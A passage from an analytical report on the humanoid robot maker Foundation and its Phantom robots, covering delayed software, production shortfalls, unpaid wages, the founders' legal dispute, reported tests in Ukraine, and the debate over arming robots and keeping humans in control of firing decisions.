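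Cortex II may not be running on Phantom 2 yet. Antipov and InternetUA both wrote in November that Foundation had presented the two together. But two weeks later, the company's announcement listed Cortex II under what "comes next" and called it "the step that turns a strong machine into a capable worker". This suggests that Foundation launched Phantom 2 in November without the software meant to make it useful.

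### Ukraine and the US military

No Phantom 2 appears to have reached Ukraine in 2026. InternetUA, writing six days after the launch, mentions only the two MK-1s. Maxwell (2026), in *SF Robotics Startup Founders Sue Each Other Over Millions as Employees Wait*, says that Foundation has "explored deploying" unarmed robots to Ukraine, but not that any arrived. If Pathak's "within the year" meant twelve months, the company has until late May 2027 to keep the promise.

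Foundation now puts more emphasis on industry. Its December announcement says Phantom 2 is for heavy industry and defence, but the workplaces it lists are mines, ports, construction sites and production lines. In the announcement, Pathak says the company exists "to build the best heavy industrial robots in the world". The change could be sensible, because a port has mains power, few drones and people nearby who can pick up a fallen robot. It also makes an early return to Ukraine seem less likely.

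The US military target looks doubtful too. Production would start only months before the 12-to-18-month window opens, and the armed forces would still have to test the robots, buy them and train people to use them. Foundation has been talking to many possible customers. According to Wilkins, it was talking to the Department of Homeland Security in the spring about patrolling the Mexican border. But its known military contracts are for research, and InternetUA notes that it is unclear whether they will lead to large orders.

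### How many robots Foundation has built

Foundation built fewer than 200 robots in 2026, according to a company source whom NBC Bay Area cited and Maxwell quotes. When the station visited in 2025, the founders predicted that by the end of 2026 they would be making robots at a rate of 10,000 to 20,000 a year. The low end of that range is more than 800 a month, while Foundation averaged fewer than 20 a month in 2026.

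The source didn't separate Phantom 2 from the MK-1. Earlier in the year, Pathak had said the company had rolled out around ten robots, so either most of the 200 were recent or the two men were counting different things. A production count also doesn't show how many of the robots work.

Foundation's longer-term goals were larger still. TechCentral.ie's *US army eyes rollout of robots with human-like capabilities* (2025) reported a goal of 50,000 Phantoms for the US military by 2027. Later the company aimed to reach 40,000 a year by the end of 2027. Manufacturers worldwide shipped just over 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Foundation would have to produce about that many a year, starting from fewer than 200.

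The production plan that came with Phantom 2 is more modest. Antipov reports that production will start in California in early 2027 with a few hundred robots, and that Foundation wants to reach several thousand by the end of the year. According to Focal News, the founders had planned to move to a larger space and make 5,000 in 2027. Even 5,000 would be at least 25 times the 2026 output.

A court case provides rare independent evidence of what the parts cost. Focal News reports that in 2025 Foundation ordered $2.2 million of components from Baro Studio, a South Korean manufacturer, as part of a plan to build 100 robots. If the order covered all 100, the components from this one supplier came to $22,000 per robot, more than the company's long-term target of under $20,000 for a whole robot.

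If Phantom 2's parts cost half as much, as Pathak says, the figure would fall to $11,000 per robot, and the $20,000 target might be possible at large volumes. But Baro, a supplier, sued Foundation in August for $1.25 million in unpaid manufacturing costs, so it is unlikely to ship thousands of parts on credit.

### Whether the company can pay for production

Foundation needs a lot of money before it can make robots in large numbers. At $11,000 per robot, the Baro-type components for 1,000 robots would cost $11 million. Foundation has raised the same amount in total, according to data from the financial data company Pitchbook cited in *S. Korean firm plans $150 million lifeline for Eric Trump-backed robot maker* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Korea Times.

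Foundation was short of cash by the summer. Economy Media's *Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup Foundation Misses Payroll, CNBC Says* (2026) reports that staff waited about two days for their pay in August, until an existing investor provided a short-term loan. Foundation missed the 30 October payday and still hadn't paid its employees on 14 November, four days before it unveiled Phantom 2.

Maxwell reports that a company spokesperson confirmed delays in three pay periods but said Foundation had since paid two of them and would eventually pay everyone. The company's roughly 80 employees have also lost their health coverage. Engineers who aren't sure they'll be paid may leave, which would be a serious problem just before a new product goes into production.

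Pathak is relying on Base Group, a South Korean conglomerate that he says will invest $150 million. In an email to staff on 8 November, he called the missed wages "a timing issue, not an existential one". Four days later he described a long-term partnership, including a joint venture to supply aluminium for the robots and lithium for their batteries. Base Group confirmed only that it was considering an investment. The money would make the 2027 plan far more believable, but the December announcement about Foundation's board and advisers doesn't mention Base Group.

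The founders' dispute makes it harder to raise money from anyone else. LeBlanc's lawsuit alleges that Foundation owes around $7 million to vendors and creditors, and that Pathak fired him for raising concerns about missed wages and a $4.6 million company loan that Pathak used to buy a house. Foundation's lawyers say the loan was legal and that investors knew about it, while LeBlanc says they weren't told. Pathak told staff that the loan had nothing to do with the cash shortage. The lawyers also accuse LeBlanc of misusing company money, which he denies. No court has ruled on these allegations, but neither side disputes that Pathak received the loan.

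LeBlanc also argues that Pathak needed the board's unanimous approval to dismiss him, so a new investor would have to consider that a court might reopen the question of who runs the company. Foundation has meanwhile put its largest investor, Dmitriy Chebotarev, on the board. Another new director, Richie Mathews, is to look for a permanent chief financial officer and finish the financial plan for 2027, when the company intends to build several thousand robots.

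## Whether the tests were a step towards armed robots

In June 2026 Pathak told the BBC that weaponisation was part of the testing in Ukraine, according to the report republished by Hiru News. Most other accounts describe unarmed robots that carried supplies or scouted, and Ukrainian News had reported in a March headline that the Phantoms would not hold weapons yet.

Pathak's next interview makes the June remark harder to take literally. In July, according to Politis, he told Euronews that he expected to begin testing weapons options "as early as next year", building on the Ukrainian pilots. If Foundation had already been testing weapons in June, he would probably not have put the start of such tests in 2027. Most likely, his June remark described his whole plan for Ukraine, including later robots. The MK-1's weak hands support this reading, since Pathak also told the BBC that the next set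 would have wrists to help the robot fire weapons.

No known account describes a Phantom firing or holding a weapon in Ukraine. If Craig Smith is right that the robots never crossed the border, they can't have done either.

Some coverage suggests that the robots tested in Ukraine were armed. The summary of Open Magazine's *Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Warfare or Just Expensive Science Fiction?* (2026) refers to trials of "armed Phantom units" there, though the BBC had not said that the robots were armed. In July, the German broadcaster ntv's *Eric Trumps humanoide Kampfroboter kommen näher* (2026) labelled a picture of an MK-1 loading a mortar "Test with Ukrainian military", but the known mortar demonstration took place in the United States.

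The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries. In March, *Deployment of AI-Powered Humanoid Soldier Robots in Ukraine* (2026), an entry in the monitor, listed "combat and reconnaissance roles". By May, another entry, *Autonomous Humanoid Combat Robots Tested in Ukraine by US Startup*, described the robots as doing logistics, with combat as a later aim. Neither entry is independent evidence of what happened.

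### What "weaponisation" could mean

In the BBC interview, Pathak used "frontline weaponisation" to mean fighting, in which the robot engages and neutralises threats. He also contrasted Ukraine with the US military pilot, where the robots handle weapons but don't fire them. Taken literally, this implies that the Ukrainian tests were to include firing. But people also use the word for much less:

- **Carrying:** The robot transports a rifle or ammunition as cargo. This is ordinary supply work.
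- **Handling:** It grips, passes or loads a weapon that somebody else will fire.
- **Placing explosives:** The Independent reports that Foundation was due to begin tests with a US Marine Corps course on breaking into buildings. Phantoms would learn to attach charges to doors, so that no Marine has to stand there.
- **Firing by remote control:** A person aims through the headset and decides when to shoot.
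- **Choosing targets:** The software decides that someone is an enemy and fires, with or without a person's approval.

To fire a rifle, a robot must withstand the recoil as well as pull the trigger. One shot from an M-16 would push an 80-kilogram robot backwards at less than 10 centimetres a second, which it could probably absorb. An automatic burst of ten shots could push it at about 75 centimetres a second, enough to make it step back or fall unless it leaned into the recoil. Carrying a crate into a building would test the robot's balance, but not its aim or its software's ability to tell a soldier from a civilian.

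### Weapons at headquarters

When TIME visited Foundation in San Francisco in late February, a Phantom was holding a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica M-16. LeBlanc, who was still with the company, said the aim was for the robot to use any weapon a person can. TIME's article doesn't describe it firing any of the weapons it held. The article also covered the shipment to Ukraine, which may be one reason later coverage conflated the display with the shipment.

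In the July mortar demonstration, the MK-1 failed to finish loading the shells. Scott Patterson, an 11-year Marine veteran who runs a laundry-robot company, told Focal News after watching a video of it that the job didn't need a humanoid: "You just make an auto turret." A purpose-built loader would almost certainly be faster and more reliable. A humanoid makes sense only if an army wants one machine to operate many of the weapons it already owns. That is LeBlanc's argument, but such a machine would need far better hands than the MK-1's.

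The Pentagon's interest seems to be at an early stage. A spokesman told TIME that the Pentagon "continues to explore" militarised humanoid prototypes. Colby Adcock runs the military AI company Scout AI and sits on the board of Figure AI, a humanoid maker, so he has some reason to be optimistic. Even so, he estimated in March that humanoids were probably a couple of years from combat, which would mean about 2028.

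### Who decides when a Phantom fires

Foundation loosened its public position on human control as it talked more about combat. In November 2025, Electronics360 reported Foundation's assurance that people would operate the robots and make the final decision to fire. NextGen Defense also reported that Phantom would not have full autonomy in combat decisions. In March 2026, Foundation told TIME that it intended to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve an attack before the robot can carry it out.

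By May the company was allowing exceptions. According to The Next Web, Pathak said some armed uses would keep human confirmation, but robots would have to decide for themselves in certain situations where time was short. In June he told the BBC that a robot might also need to fire on its own to avoid a catastrophic outcome. He saw other cases where human authorisation mattered less, but the BBC's report doesn't describe them.

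The exception for urgent situations could cover much of the work Foundation wants the robot to do. Pathak wants Phantoms to enter buildings ahead of soldiers, and in an interview quoted by Tangermann he said the first robot in must be "deadly", because enemies won't reveal themselves to a docile one. If the robot needed three seconds to send a picture to an operator and receive a decision, a person running at 5 metres a second could cover 15 metres in that time, which is longer than most rooms. If that counted as too little time to consult the operator, the robot would be firing on its own in the place where it is most likely to meet a family hiding from the fighting.

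A different problem with the catastrophe exception is that somebody has to recognise the catastrophe. A person watching closely enough to do that could usually approve the shot as well. If nobody is watching, the software has to identify the catastrophe, which is difficult. TIME gives the example of a child with open scissors running towards a soldier. A person would see at once that the danger is small, but a system trained to detect sharp objects and fast movement might not.

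A commander could limit the danger by authorising autonomous fire beforehand for one building and ten minutes, after checking that civilians had left. Foundation has not published any such limits.

### Why jamming pushes towards autonomy

Human approval to fire depends on a communications link. The robot detects a possible target and sends the data to an operator, who permits or refuses the shot. If Russian jamming blocks the signal in either direction, a robot that must wait for permission cannot fire, even if it is facing an enemy who can shoot it.

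Some militaries and engineers prefer a looser arrangement called *human on the loop*, in which the robot acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. If jamming cuts the link, the robot can keep firing and the operator cannot stop it, unless the designers have programmed it to cease fire when that happens.

An army that keeps losing robots to jamming therefore has a strong reason to drop human approval. This has already happened with some aerial drones in Ukraine. Jennifer Kavanagh, director of military analysis at the Washington think tank Defense Priorities, called it "a slippery slope". She pointed out that neither side in a war can see what the other is doing, so each may assume that its enemy has already removed the human and feel free to do the same.

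Developers could choose to keep a person in control despite jamming, rather than make the robot autonomous, but each way of doing so would make the robot less useful. It could trail a fibre-optic cable, as some drones do, although the cable might snag on a door frame or trip the robot. The operator could stay in the next room, where a weak signal would still get through, but would then be close to the fighting. Or the robot could hold its fire and withdraw.

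### Would armed humanoids save lives?

Foundation's founders argue that every robot sent into a fight spares a soldier. LeBlanc called this a moral imperative. He also expected robots to show more restraint than soldiers, because they wouldn't commit war crimes under stress. Pathak thinks it is dangerous for other makers of legged robots to refuse to arm them, because China is developing the technology too.

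Kavanagh replies that "the human cost of war sometimes keeps us out of war". A government that expects none of its soldiers to die may be more willing to start a war. TIME gives the example of a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Sending an uncrewed American ship through it would feel less confrontational than sending a crewed one, which would be a grave step. Sinking the uncrewed ship would also feel less confrontational, so each side might take risks that lead to a full war.

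Both arguments could be correct. If robots halved a country's losses in each war but its government fought twice as often, the country would lose as many soldiers as before, and the people on the other side would suffer twice as many wars. Nobody knows how large either effect would be.

The founders argue that humanoid robots would deter war. Pathak said that many wars would end before they began if the US military could show 100,000 working robots. LeBlanc compared giant humanoid armies to nuclear weapons, saying they would cancel out each side's advantage. But he also predicted that robot battles would become "an economic conflict", which is hard to reconcile with deterrence. Nuclear weapons deter war because the losses would be unbearable. A war in which only machines are lost is much less frightening, so it should be easier to start, at least for the richer side.

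### Precision and responsibility

Pathak's other main argument is precision. Tangermann reported that Pathak told the Wall Street Journal an army could send humanoids into a building to reach a target instead of bombing the building. Pathak also told Euronews that a bomb would be cheaper for anyone who wanted mass destruction, so humanoids make sense only where precision matters.

This argument is persuasive when the alternative is a bomb, which can kill everyone in a building. But armies have other options. TIME describes small drones in Ukraine that fly through windows to kill particular people. Soldiers can also search a building, at great risk to themselves. Precision also depends on identifying the right person, since a robot can shoot accurately and still kill the wrong one.

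If an armed robot's software misjudged a target, it might be hard to hold anyone responsible. The commander could blame the software, and the programmer could blame the way the army used it. Bonnie Docherty, who lectures at Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, told TIME that the legal, ethical and accountability concerns "outweigh any potential benefits". The roboticist and philosopher Peter Asaro, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, regards the matter as one of human dignity, because a machine can't understand what it means to kill someone. Better cameras or a lower error rate wouldn't resolve that objection.

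Pathak told Euronews he saw no reason to treat humanoids differently from armed drones and ground robots. He has a point under existing law. No treaty deals specifically with humanoid or autonomous weapons, and the ordinary rules of war, which require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, apply to all three. But Docherty and Asaro object to any machine making life-and-death decisions, whatever its shape, so his comparison doesn't address their concern.

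Nicole van Rooijen, who heads the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, shares their worries and adds one specific to humanoids. She told the BBC that people may come to trust human-like machines as they see more of them in civilian life, and so misjudge the danger when one is armed. The Phantom is black and faceless, and its unfriendly look may reduce the risk. But Foundation hopes to sell robots to ports and factories as well as armies, so civilians could get used to seeing the same model do harmless work.

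Van Rooijen wants international rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and more than 120 countries support one, though the United States, Russia and Israel have been reluctant. Negotiators in Geneva have discussed banning systems that are inherently unpredictable or that pick out people by biometric data such as faces. Other autonomous weapons would face limits on where and how long they could operate, and would need a switch that lets a person stop them. A Phantom that fired only with approval could probably meet such rules, but one that used Pathak's exceptions would have more trouble, especially if jamming disabled the switch.

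### What the Ukraine tests add

Even if a Phantom did carry supplies into a building, as reported, it made no decision about whom to shoot, so the test can't support Pathak's claim of precision or his critics' fear of mistakes. The tests are better evidence of what Foundation intended. Pathak presented the pilots as groundwork for weapons testing, and experience of moving around buildings would be useful for an armed robot as well as an unarmed one.

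Ukraine was already using armed, non-humanoid ground robots before Foundation's reported shipment. In late January, three Russian soldiers surrendered to one, according to The Independent. Small Wars Journal describes a single ground robot, costing between $10,000 and $30,000, that held a position that would otherwise have required infantry. These cases are much better evidence of what armed robots can do than anything reported about the Phantom.

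Interest in armed humanoids continues in Ukraine without Foundation. *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the former minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, hopes to get humanoid-like robots into combat in six months and to see an attack without foot soldiers in a year. He set those targets in September, so the six-month target falls around the end of March 2027, a few months after Foundation hopes to begin making Phantom 2.
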